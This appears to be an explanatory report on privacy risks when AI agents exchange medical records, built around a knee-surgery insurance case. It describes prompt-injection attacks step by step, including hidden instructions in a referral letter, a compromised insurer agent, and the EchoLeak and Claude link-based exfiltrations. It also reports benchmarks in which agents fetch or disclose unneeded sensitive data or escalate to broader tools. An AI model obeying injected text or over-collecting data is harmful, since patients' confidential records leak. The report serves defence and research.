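| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

Across all models, 41.7% of runs leaked data in a message or in memory but not in the final answer. In health care, the figure was 62.4%. The 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those without any leak, though the paper describes it as the share of violations that output checks miss. A check of the final answer would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked.

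These results don't establish that two agents leak more than one. A single agent has no other agent to message, and the main comparison counted only its final answers, although a single agent can also leak through tools and logs. In a smaller sample, the same five models sent unneeded sensitive data to tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios.

Half of the scenarios included an attack, but attacks explain little of the leakage. In the attack-free runs, messages still leaked 69.3% of the time and answers 26.6%. The choice of scenarios seems to matter more. In a separate attack-free sample, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs, depending on the software framework. In another, used to test defences, answers leaked more often than the internal channels (48% against 31%). The exact percentages are therefore much less certain than the finding that messages can leak even when the answer does not.

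An instruction to protect privacy mostly reduced leaks in the answers that users would see. In that last sample, leaks in answers fell from 48% to 19%, but leaks in the internal channels fell only from 31% to 29%. In a separate trial of 120 scenarios, a filter on the internal channels cut their leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required agents to share data that the filter blocked.

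Both agents in these runs belonged to the same system, and El Yagoubi and colleagues don't claim that every excessive message between them is a breach of confidentiality. Such a message may still break a minimisation rule and leave more data for an attacker to find. When the hospital's agent sends a message to the insurer's agent, it discloses the data to another organisation, and there may be no final answer for a person to check. None of these studies tested a real exchange between two organisations.

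### Keeping secrets in a negotiation

Agents may also have to discuss a case in which private information affects the outcome. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 200 simulated negotiations, in which three to seven agents try to agree on a proposal within ten rounds. Each agent has some facts that it may share and others that would harm its user if they came out. In a negotiation over renewable energy, for example, an official's agent must hide plans for a data centre, but it tells another agent that a huge new project is coming.

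In one version, the agents had to infer which facts were private. In the other, the instructions listed the private facts and the penalties for revealing them. GPT-5 then read each conversation and judged whether the agents had revealed each fact, fully or in part.

| Model | Private facts leaked without a list | Private facts leaked despite explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
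| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Explicit instructions reduced leaks by between 4 and 10 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's leak rate with explicit instructions, but its results table gives that as the rate without them.) Most leaks were hints rather than full disclosures. With instructions, GPT-5 fully revealed 5.0% of the private facts and partly revealed another 20.0%.

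The agents seldom got a deal in return. Even without the explicit instructions, GPT-4's agents reached agreement in only 13.5% of negotiations and GPT-5's in 5.3%, while Claude Opus 4.1's and Llama 4 Maverick's never did. Models that leaked more tended to satisfy more of the task's conditions, which suggests a trade-off between privacy and success, but GPT-5 leaked the least and satisfied the most conditions.

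These rates don't predict how many chart entries an agent would release, because the secrets in MAGPIE are relevant to the negotiation, while the knee patient's psychiatric notes are irrelevant to the operation. The study is more relevant to agents that use ordinary language to agree on what data they need, which HL7's community is testing. If the insurer's agent asked whether anything else might affect recovery, the hospital's agent could hint at the addiction treatment without sending a record.

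### Synthetic records and automated graders

All of these experiments used invented people and simulated tools or conversations, so they don't give a rate for working hospitals. The rate there could be lower, because real access controls would block some of the lookups that the simulated tools allowed. Several studies also filled their tasks with sensitive details, which gave models more chances to ask for or share too much than they would have in most everyday work. But the rate could also be higher, because the tools in *Accessed, never disclosed* separated identifiers neatly from clinical data, while a surgeon's free-text note mixes them together.

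Searching for exact values reliably finds copied identifiers but can miss paraphrases, so some of the access that Lee and colleagues counted as silent may have appeared in the answer in other words. AgentLeak used a language model to catch paraphrases, which made up about four-fifths of the leaks in its breakdown. In testing, the model missed 7.4% of leaks and raised false alarms on 4.8% of clean passages. El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because of the missed leaks, but false alarms push the rates up. A human expert reviewed 100 detected leaks and agreed with 94.

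MAGPIE's results depend even more on the grader, because deciding whether a remark is a harmful hint is harder than finding a copied number. GPT-5 judged every conversation, including its own, which could partly explain its lead over Claude Opus 4.1 with instructions (25.0% against 31.6%).

Counting tool calls avoids having to grade text, but people still have to decide which calls a task needs. In *OverAct*, two annotators following a written policy agreed closely on this, but two clinicians might agree less about which parts of a chart are relevant to a knee operation.

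### Do more capable models take less?

More capable models generally follow stated limits better. In MAGPIE, GPT-5 leaked less than half as much as GPT-4 when the instructions listed the secrets. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made almost no unneeded identity lookups under any policy that didn't ask for them, although the researchers tested each with only one set of wordings.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, found large differences between models in a related test. Each of their 544 scenarios offered three narrow tools and three with broader powers or access, and any of the six could complete the task. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, and the researchers recorded whether the model turned to a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. In the health care scenarios, Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so in 1.5% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 3.1%, compared with 33.8%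 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 64.6% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

*OverAct* found the opposite. Within the Qwen family, the ratio of tools called to tools needed rose from 1.50 for Qwen3.6-Flash to 1.65 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 1.74 for Qwen3.7-Max. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had double the ratio of the older DeepSeek-v3, but DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the tools it needed, so its low ratio isn't a sign of restraint.

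A likely explanation is that more capable models are better at following a written limit, but when there isn't one, they also think of more data that might be useful. The studies can't confirm this, because they tested different models on different tasks. They also didn't test the strongest models available in December 2026, which may do better.

General safety training is not a dependable substitute for a stated limit, because refusing harmful tasks is a different skill from choosing the smaller of two permitted searches. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained with other researchers' methods to refuse harmful tasks. Its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

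### Why agents take and share too much

The incentive to finish the task is probably the most important cause. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a choice between two errors. Leaving out a needed item has one cost, and fetching an unneeded item has another. An agent that minimises its expected cost fetches an item whenever

probability that the task needs it > cost of an unneeded item ÷ (cost of a missing item + cost of an unneeded item)

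If a missing document is nine times as bad for the insurer's agent as an unneeded one, the agent should request every entry whose chance of being needed is above 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. That threshold rises to 50% if the two errors are equally bad. If extra data does the agent no harm, the threshold is zero and it should request the whole chart.

Zhang and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, not a proven account of what happens inside a model. It fits their finding that excess hardly changed when they adjusted the randomness of the models' output, which suggests a consistent tendency rather than chance. Yang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from training. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of choosing narrow tools and then penalised it for turning to broad ones too early. Its unnecessary use of broad tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%.

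Agents are more likely to seek broader access after a failure. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. Similarly, an insurer's agent whose request for an X-ray report times out might ask for the complete chart next, although the timeout doesn't change how much data the decision needs.

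Agents also make more unneeded tool calls when their permissions are broader. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a list of exactly the tools that a request needed, the models stopped calling unneeded tools and still called 95% of the needed ones. When they added unneeded tools to the list, extra calls rose roughly in proportion. Making more tools available also increased extra calls, which levelled off at about 24 tools.

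Queries that return whole records give an agent data it did not specifically choose. The identity tool in *Accessed, never disclosed* returned all ten fields at once, so a model that needed only a telephone number also received the social security number. Files can be worse. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that files usually have no access rules of their own, and an agent that can open one can read all of it. No study here varied the size of the returned record while keeping the task the same, so how much record size contributes is unknown. Agents that delegate a job also tend to pass on the full context in their messages instead of selecting from it.

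Unclear norms are the remaining cause. Zhang and colleagues wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of the same requests, all needing the same tools. Models called almost no unnecessary tools when requests were precise, but 2.7 times as many tools as necessary when they were vague. Models also misjudge what is private. In *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the negotiation test, GPT-4o classified 25.2% of private items as shareable and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.6%, while people made such errors 10.2% of the time. Even when told what was private, GPT-4o disclosed private information in 59.9% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50.5%.

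For the knee operation, a written list of eight entries would make the request precise. But as long as the hospital's agent can open the whole chart, the list is only an instruction, and the agent might not follow it.

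## How does prompt injection make agents leak records, and what prevents it?

An agent that normally keeps to the list of eight entries may release more if an attacker gives it different instructions. Prompt injection lets an attacker obtain records without breaking into the hospital's systems, because the agent sends them using its own legitimate access. The best models of 2026 resist most of these attacks in tests, and some system designs can block an attack even when the model follows the injected instructions. Neither protection determines how much of a chart the insurer needs.

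### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and messages from other agents as a single sequence of text, whereas a conventional database program keeps its commands separate from the records it works on. Willison explains that models can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). A sentence in a document can therefore redirect an agent as if the agent's operator had written it.

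Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Strict rules about what a form accepts can stop SQL injection, but Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language is too flexible for such rules. A referral letter, for example, may properly ask the surgeon to send back the MRI report. An agent that ignored every request in a letter would be of little use, so it has to work out which ones to follow.

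### Three conditions for a leak

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection when an agent has access to private data, reads text that an outsider could have written, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the agent can't send data out, malicious text might still corrupt its output, but the attacker receives no data.

Agents that exchange records meet all three conditions. The hospital's agent can open the chart, reads letters and messages from outside, and sends replies to other organisations. The insurer's agent is just as exposed because it holds other patients' claims, reads documents from many hospitals, and sends requests to those hospitals.

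Willison advises removing one of the conditions, usually the ability to send data out. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. A hospital could block its agent from the open web, but it can't block replies to the insurer, because sending records is the agent's job.

Security researchers at Meta turned the three conditions into a "Rule of Two". According to AgentWiki, an agent may meet at most two of them in one session unless a person supervises it. A hospital could follow the rule by splitting the work between an agent that reads letters but can't send anything and another that sends coded FHIR entries but never reads free text. This wouldn't fully work in the knee case, because the insurer needs two consultation notes, which are free text.

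### A letter in the chart

Suppose one of the 200 entries is a scanned referral letter from an outside clinic. Someone has added a sentence to it, in print too small for a person to notice, telling AI agents to attach the 14 psychiatric notes to their reply and copy it to another address. The insurer's agent asks for the eight entries about the knee. The letter isn't one of them, but the hospital's agent reads it while searching the whole chart for those eight. If the agent follows the added instruction, it leaks the psychiatric notes even though the insurer's request was proper.

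Checking the requester's identity and purpose code would not have stopped the attack, because the request really did come from the insurer and the code was correct. Both checks examine the request, and the injected sentence was in a letter already in the hospital's records. An agent that retrieved only the eight entries would never have read that letter, so fetching less data also reduces the chance of an agent reading injected text. Some risk remains, since an attacker might get the same sentence into a consultation note.

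### A compromised insurer's agent

The attack can also come through the request. Suppose the insurer's agent has read a malicious document and is following an attacker's instructions. It asks the hospital's agent for the psychiatric notes, gives "payment" as the purpose and adds a plausible reason, such as checking that the patient could manage the rehabilitation exercises. The hospital's agent sends the notes, and the insurer's agent passes them to the attacker.

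The request carries valid credentials because a compromised agent keeps them. Its purpose code is one the insurer is allowed to use, and the hospital can't inspect the insurer's agent for signs of tampering.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a confused deputy attack, in which an agent with little access gets another with more access to act on its behalf. The paper identifies four other routes into a system of agents: users' own queries, results from tools, poisoned document collections and untrusted third-party agents. A hospital that checks only the documents its agent retrieves would miss an attack that arrives as a message from a trusted partner.

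### EchoLeak

Security researchers at Aim Labs showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files, was vulnerable to an attack much like the one in the referral letter. Reddy and Gujral describe how this vulnerability, called EchoLeak, worked. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the email's text led it to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically loaded an image from that address, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

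Microsoft had three defences against this, and the attack got past each one. A classifier looked for prompt injections, but the email read like a normal request to a colleague. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The software loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any address.

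Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it to steal data. Willison lists similar exploits that researchers had reported since April 2023, so Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a product in use is doubtful. It may well have been the first to need no click.

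Researchers have continued to find such gaps. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes one that Ayush Paul found in Anthropic's Claude in July 2026. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. Paul built a website whose links stood for letters, and Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer by following permitted links in the order that spelled them out. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

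### How often attacks succeed now

Most of the detailed figures are for Anthropic's models. The figures below come from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. These sources report results from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) and from tests by the security firm Gray Swan.

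| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, earlier test | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, earlier test | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 2026 test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, 2026 test | 15 | 2.8% |
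| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 2026 test | 15 | 2.0% |

The tests differ, so the table doesn't show a single trend, but the last three rows are comparable and show clear improvement. In a separate test with 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model matched or improved on Fable 5 in every prompt injection test.

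Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. Opus 4.5 resisted more than 95% of single attacks, but within ten tries attacks succeeded in a third of cases. An attacker can send a hospital many letters, or send the same letter to many hospitals, at almost no cost.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Both attacks in the knee case would come from outside content.

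The strongest result is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in auto mode, where software approves or blocks the agent's actions instead of the user. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 scenarios, and none of 720 attack attempts succeeded. Even if the attempts were all independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Willison welcomed the figures but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of the job. A request from a compromised insurer would be hard to stop for the same reason. None of these tests measured attacks on medical records that pass between organisations.

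### Training, filters and human approval

Developers train models to treat the text in documents as information rather than orders, which makes attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out. Ji and colleagues tested SecAlign, a defence of this kind, in a simulated smart home and found that a guest could still quite easily get the owner's agent to open the front door.

Detection filters look for attacks before or after the model reads them. Anthropic scans tool results for injected instructions, and in auto mode a second classifier blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past both. Willison is sceptical of filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. A filter might catch the unusual sentence in the referral letter, but it has much less to detect in a compromised insurer's request,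 which need not contain anything unusual.

Requiring a person to approve each release offers limited protection because people approve too readily. Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid software testers that replaced one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these actions. Hospital staff might take more care with a patient's chart than the testers took with computer commands, but a clerk who approves hundreds of proper releases a day will probably start to skim them.

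### CaMeL plans before it reads

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, assume that some attacks will fool the model and try to limit the damage. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, which splits the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software:

1. A privileged model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never sees the documents.
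2. A quarantined model reads the documents and extracts values from them, such as the date of a steroid injection. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks this information against a security policy and blocks calls that break it.

In the knee case, the plan would name the eight entries and the insurer's address before any model opened the chart. Text in the referral letter could then not add psychiatric notes or a second recipient, because the quarantined model that reads the letter can't change which entries are sent or who receives them. The letter might still cause that model to report a wrong date.

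Whether CaMeL stops the compromised insurer's agent depends on whose request the hospital treats as trusted. Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL assumes the user's first message is harmless. If the hospital passes the insurer's message to the privileged model as the user's request, the attacker can dictate the plan. The hospital should instead write the standing instruction itself and treat the insurer's message as untrusted data. The quarantined model then extracts only the patient's identifier and the type of operation from that message.

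According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller put its task completion rate at 67%. They warn that using two models means more calls and longer waits, over ten seconds for a job such as reading ten emails. That delay would annoy a chatbot user but hardly matters when an insurer has 72 hours or more to make a decision. They also note that someone must write and maintain a policy for every tool the agents use, which would be a more serious problem for a hospital.

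### FIDES and information-flow control

Information-flow control means attaching a label to each piece of data, carrying the label along when software copies or combines the data, and checking it before the data goes anywhere. CaMeL's record of who may receive a value is one form of it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built the Microsoft system FIDES around two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two items, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

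readers of A and B combined = readers of A ∩ readers of B

Suppose the surgeon, the psychiatrist and the insurer may read the X-ray report, but only the surgeon and the psychiatrist may read a psychiatric note. If an agent summarises both documents, only the surgeon and the psychiatrist may read the summary. The agent can't send it to the insurer, even if the summary mentions the note only briefly.

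Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses one action at a time, so it can react if the MRI report is missing. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data under a variable name and shows the planning model only that name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If it needs information about the contents, it can query a separate model that has no tools and may have to answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A document can still make that answer wrong, but a single yes or no cannot contain a new instruction.

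Before each tool call, ordinary software applies two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data didn't influence the choice to take it. The agent may send data only to recipients that the data's label allows to read it. In the knee case, the first rule would stop the referral letter from triggering a new message. The second would stop the psychiatric notes from reaching the insurer, however convincing the compromised agent's reason was.

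Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, AgentDojo counted three successes, but the researchers discounted all three after inspecting them, leaving none. Their reasons for discounting cases included that the policy allowed the action, so the final count of zero does not rule out harmful actions that the policy permits.

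The protection was expensive. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | Unprotected agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES lowered the average completion rate across the four types of task to 50%, from 84% for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues emphasise that it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was subject to the same rules. The drop is smaller with stronger models, because many failures came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables. With OpenAI's o1 model, the completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better.

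Other failures were intentional, because many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the rules forbid. A hospital's agent would face the same problem if the insurer replied that it needed one more document. The hospital would have to decide in advance which follow-up requests its agent may act on.

### What these designs leave open

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains the remaining risk by distinguishing control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text can't change which actions the agent may take or the conditions for taking them. Data-flow security means that such text can't corrupt the values those actions use. Keeping the planning model away from untrusted text secures only control-flow integrity, so data-flow security needs additional policies.

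Researchers adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The plan has to anticipate everything the screen might show, so the average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance. Attackers couldn't add new actions, but a fake button could steer the agent into a harmful branch that was already in the plan. A hospital agent that queries records through FHIR has better-defined tools and should lose less performance. An agent that clicks through an old records program would need similarly large plans, lose more performance and be vulnerable to fake buttons.

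In the knee case, a corrupted value could harm the patient without leaking anything. If the referral letter led the quarantined model to report that there had been no steroid injection, the insurer might refuse the operation. The hospital can reduce this risk by sending the injection record itself instead of a model's summary of it.

FIDES also doesn't stop people from inferring confidential data from what an agent does. Suppose the hospital's agent asks for an extra consent form only when a chart contains addiction treatment. The insurer can guess that the chart contains it without receiving any entries. Tallam and Miller warn that response times and error messages can reveal information in the same way. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because preventing all such inferences would require blocking almost every outgoing message after the agent read anything confidential. A hospital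 can at least use the same reply for every patient when the agent withholds an entry.

Ji and colleagues extended this kind of control to systems with several agents. SEAgent labels every agent, tool and document collection, traces how information moves between them, and blocks paths that break a policy. No attack succeeded in their tests, and the protected agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones. But a hospital couldn't trace a chart through an insurer's agents, because A2A hides them from the hospital. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, although agents in other tests often fetched or shared unneeded data without an attack.

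### An obedient agent can still over-disclose

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced privacy mechanism, because it covers leaks that build up as an agent combines data over a session. But it relies on labels that specify who may read each entry, and a hospital could easily set them too broadly. If the hospital marks the whole chart as readable by the insurer for "payment", FIDES will let the agent send all 200 entries. Excess disclosure is then 96%, even though no attacker is involved and the agent breaks no rule. The labels also have no effect once the chart reaches the insurer, unless the insurer's systems enforce them too.

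The hospital could instead set the labels separately for each task and name the insurer as a permitted reader of only the eight entries on the list for knee operations. The check that stops an attacker from obtaining the psychiatric notes would then also stop an agent from attaching them to be thorough. Somebody still has to write the list, because neither CaMeL nor FIDES can supply it.

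## Which over-broad requests can fixed rules stop?

A hospital can check a request with ordinary code before its software retrieves any records. The code compares the request with fixed rules about the type of record, its date, the number of results and the stated purpose. Because no language model decides the outcome, text planted in a letter can't change it. In the knee case, limits on type and date would cut the 200 entries to 30, including all 8 that the insurer needs. But these limits can't pick out the knee entries among the 30, and the purpose check doesn't verify that the stated purpose is true.

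### Attaching purposes to data

This approach is more than twenty years old. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002), in *Hippocratic Databases*, proposed databases that store the purpose of each piece of personal data along with the data itself. The researchers, who worked at IBM, took the name from the doctors' oath. In their design, one table lists who outside the organisation may receive each field for each purpose and how long to keep it. Another lists which staff and programs may use it. Every query has to state a purpose, and the database checks it in three steps, which they illustrate with an online bookshop:

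1. Before the query runs, the database checks that the employee may use every requested field for that purpose. A customer service employee who asks for credit card numbers gets nothing, because only the billing program may see them.
2. While the query runs, the database hides the records of customers who haven't agreed to that purpose. A query for "recommendations" skips anyone who declined recommendations.
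3. Before returning the results, the database compares them with what that employee usually retrieves for that purpose.

The third step compares a request with what the requester normally asks for, to catch cases that the first two steps miss. Suppose a dishonest customer service employee asks for the email address of every registered customer. Customer service uses email addresses every day, so the query passes both earlier checks. The comparison would flag it if these employees normally look up fewer than 1,000 records a day, and only for customers with open orders. Similarly, an insurer's request for 200 entries would stand out if it usually asked for 8, but not if its agent always asked for complete charts.

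Agrawal and colleagues offered only an outline. Two years later, in *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases*, LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues enforced purpose rules on individual cells of a database table. They found that the checks added little processing time, so speed is not the main obstacle to enforcing such rules.

Working out the minimum is harder. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a mortgage lender that needs to know an applicant's assets only if the applicant's salary is below some threshold. Similarly, in the knee case, the insurer could ask for proof of physiotherapy only when the X-ray shows mild damage. Code can apply that condition if the hospital records the damage as a coded value, but not if the radiologist describes it in a paragraph.

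### Purpose trees

Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, arranged purposes in a tree, from general to specific. Byun and Li (2008) later published a journal version. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones, and a request must pass two tests:

- Its purpose is an allowed purpose or a more specific form of one.
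- Its purpose is not a prohibited purpose, a more specific form of one or a more general category that contains one.

If the two sets conflict, the prohibition takes precedence. For example, a hospital might divide "payment" into "prior authorisation", "claims" and "debt collection", then label the knee X-ray as allowed for payment but prohibited for debt collection.

| Stated purpose | Result | Reason |
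|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | Released | It is a specific form of payment |
| Debt collection | Refused | The label prohibits it |
| Payment | Refused | It includes debt collection |
| Research | Refused | The label doesn't allow it |

The third row is useful for data minimisation because an insurer that states only "payment" gets nothing, so it has to say which kind of payment decision it is making.

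Someone still has to label the data, because the tree doesn't determine which entries a knee operation needs. The labels can apply to a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. If the hospital labels all X-rays alike, a request for prior authorisation returns the old wrist X-ray as well as the knee X-ray. Labelling every entry separately would avoid this, but a hospital with millions of entries could hardly do it by hand.

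### Limits on type, date and time

Hospitals that use FHIR already have a way to restrict requests by record type. SMART on FHIR is HL7's standard for giving software access to health records, and it expresses permissions as "scopes". As HL7's *SMART App Launch* explains, a scope combines a type of record, the permitted actions and, optionally, search terms. A scope can cover a program that acts for a user or one that runs in the background, as a hospital's agent might. In simplified form, a scope might look like this:

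`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

It lets the software read (r) and search (s) one patient's laboratory observations, but not other observations such as blood pressure.

Early scopes were broader. HL7's *SMART Application Launch Framework Implementation Guide Release 1.0.0* described giving apps broad sets of data as consistent with common practice, and its successor added search terms to narrow scopes. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* now advises software to request only what it needs, but this is a recommendation, so a hospital that wants to enforce it must refuse to grant broader scopes. According to the same guide, a scope grants access to every record that matches it, so a scope for imaging reports would include a chest X-ray.

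Date limits work similarly. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' access to tools, has the server fill in any missing start or end date and refuse the request if

end date − start date > maximum number of days

A 365-day limit would block a request for everything since the patient's birth. But an agent could still ask for one year at a time, so the hospital should also fix which year the agent may see. The same specification lets the server remove sensitive fields from the results and hide tools the agent isn't allowed to use.

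Short-lived credentials add a limit on time. Instead of giving its agent permanent access to every chart, a hospital can issue a credential that covers one patient and a few record types and expires after an hour. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, extends this to chains of delegation. If a records officer delegates a task to one agent and that agent delegates it to a second, the second agent may do only what all three may do:

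second agent's authority = officer's permissions ∩ first agent's permissions ∩ second agent's permissions

Delegation can then never add access. It won't narrow access either if all three have broad permissions.

### Why filter before retrieval

Security products often inspect data as it leaves an organisation. Tallam argues that this is too late for agents, which may already have read, combined and summarised the data. Each step may be permissible by itself, but an agent that is allowed both to read a confidential document and to send messages can leak the document. Tallam would have the hospital use a "pre-retrieval gate", which restricts the records an agent can search before it retrieves any.

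A filter on the hospital's replies might catch an attached psychiatric note but miss a sentence that paraphrases it. An agent that never receives the note can't leak it in either form. Lee and colleagues also conclude that written instructions alone are not enough.

Tallam's case rests mainly on reasoning about system design. The paper's tests cover only the component that makes policy decisions, which took a few millionths of a second per decision, and not a complete system with working agents. With early filtering, an agent that sees only the filtered records may not notice that something it needs is missing. Replies also still need checking, because a note that passes the filter can still contain irrelevant details.

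### Turning a written policy into code

A hospital's privacy policy is usually written in ordinary language. "Policy as code" means rewriting such a policy as rules that software can apply. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is designed for writing these rules.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to draft Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a clinical policy. Ordinary software then checked the draft for errors and contradictions, and another model compared it with the original text. Once the rules were in use, Cedar applied them without calling a language model.

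The clinical policy had 88 rules and came from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), whose researchers had coded 23 of them by hand. Four of the Cedar rules limit what an agent can look up:

| Aim of the rule | What the code tests | Times it blocked a call |
|---|---|---|
| Use records only for patient care | If the call states a purpose, it must be exactly "patient care" | 2 |
| Retrieve only what the task needs | The call must not ask for more than 50 results | 139 |
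| Keep to one patient per session | The call must not name a different patient | 50 |
| Don't search without a patient | A search for clinical data must identify the patient | 11 |

The second rule, "only what the task needs", lost much of its meaning when it was translated into a limit of 50 results. Mondl and colleagues chose that number because legitimate queries in their data were typically for 10 or fewer. The limit would stop an agent from requesting all 200 entries at once, but the agent could still collect the entire chart with four requests for 50 entries each. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep a running total and give it to Cedar, which evaluates each call separately.

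Mondl and colleagues left out five other privacy rules because no fixed test could express them. These told the agent to:

- refuse requests for health information unrelated to care;
- refuse to help re-identify people;
- summarise information instead of reproducing it;
- avoid direct identifiers;
- avoid pasting full records.

All five depend on what a piece of text means, and several are central to data minimisation.

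Mondl and colleagues tested the Cedar rules by replaying recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a set of simulated tasks with medical records. They counted a run as blocked if Cedar blocked it at any point.

| How the agent reached the records | Ordinary tasks blocked | Adversarial tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct queries to the server | 91 of 300 (30.3%) | 36 of 50 (72.0%) |
| Purpose-built tools | 173 of 300 (57.7%) | 41 of 50 (82.0%) |
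| The same tools with the 23 hand-coded rules | 167 of 300 (55.7%) | 42 of 49 (85.7%) |

The last row shows that the Cedar rules covered parts of the policy that the hand-coded rules didn't. Mondl and colleagues measured policy coverage but not whether agents could still do their work, so blocking those runs may not have been useful. A hospital could hardly use a system that stopped more than half of its ordinary tasks. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to confirm the patient and the content with the user before changing a record.

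Fixed rules can stop improper reading as well as improper changes. With the purpose-built tools, Cedar blocked 173 runs, of which 79 had tried to change a record. The other 94, out of 216 runs that made no such attempt, must have broken other rules. These figures contradict Mondl and colleagues' description of runs that only read data as impossible to block.

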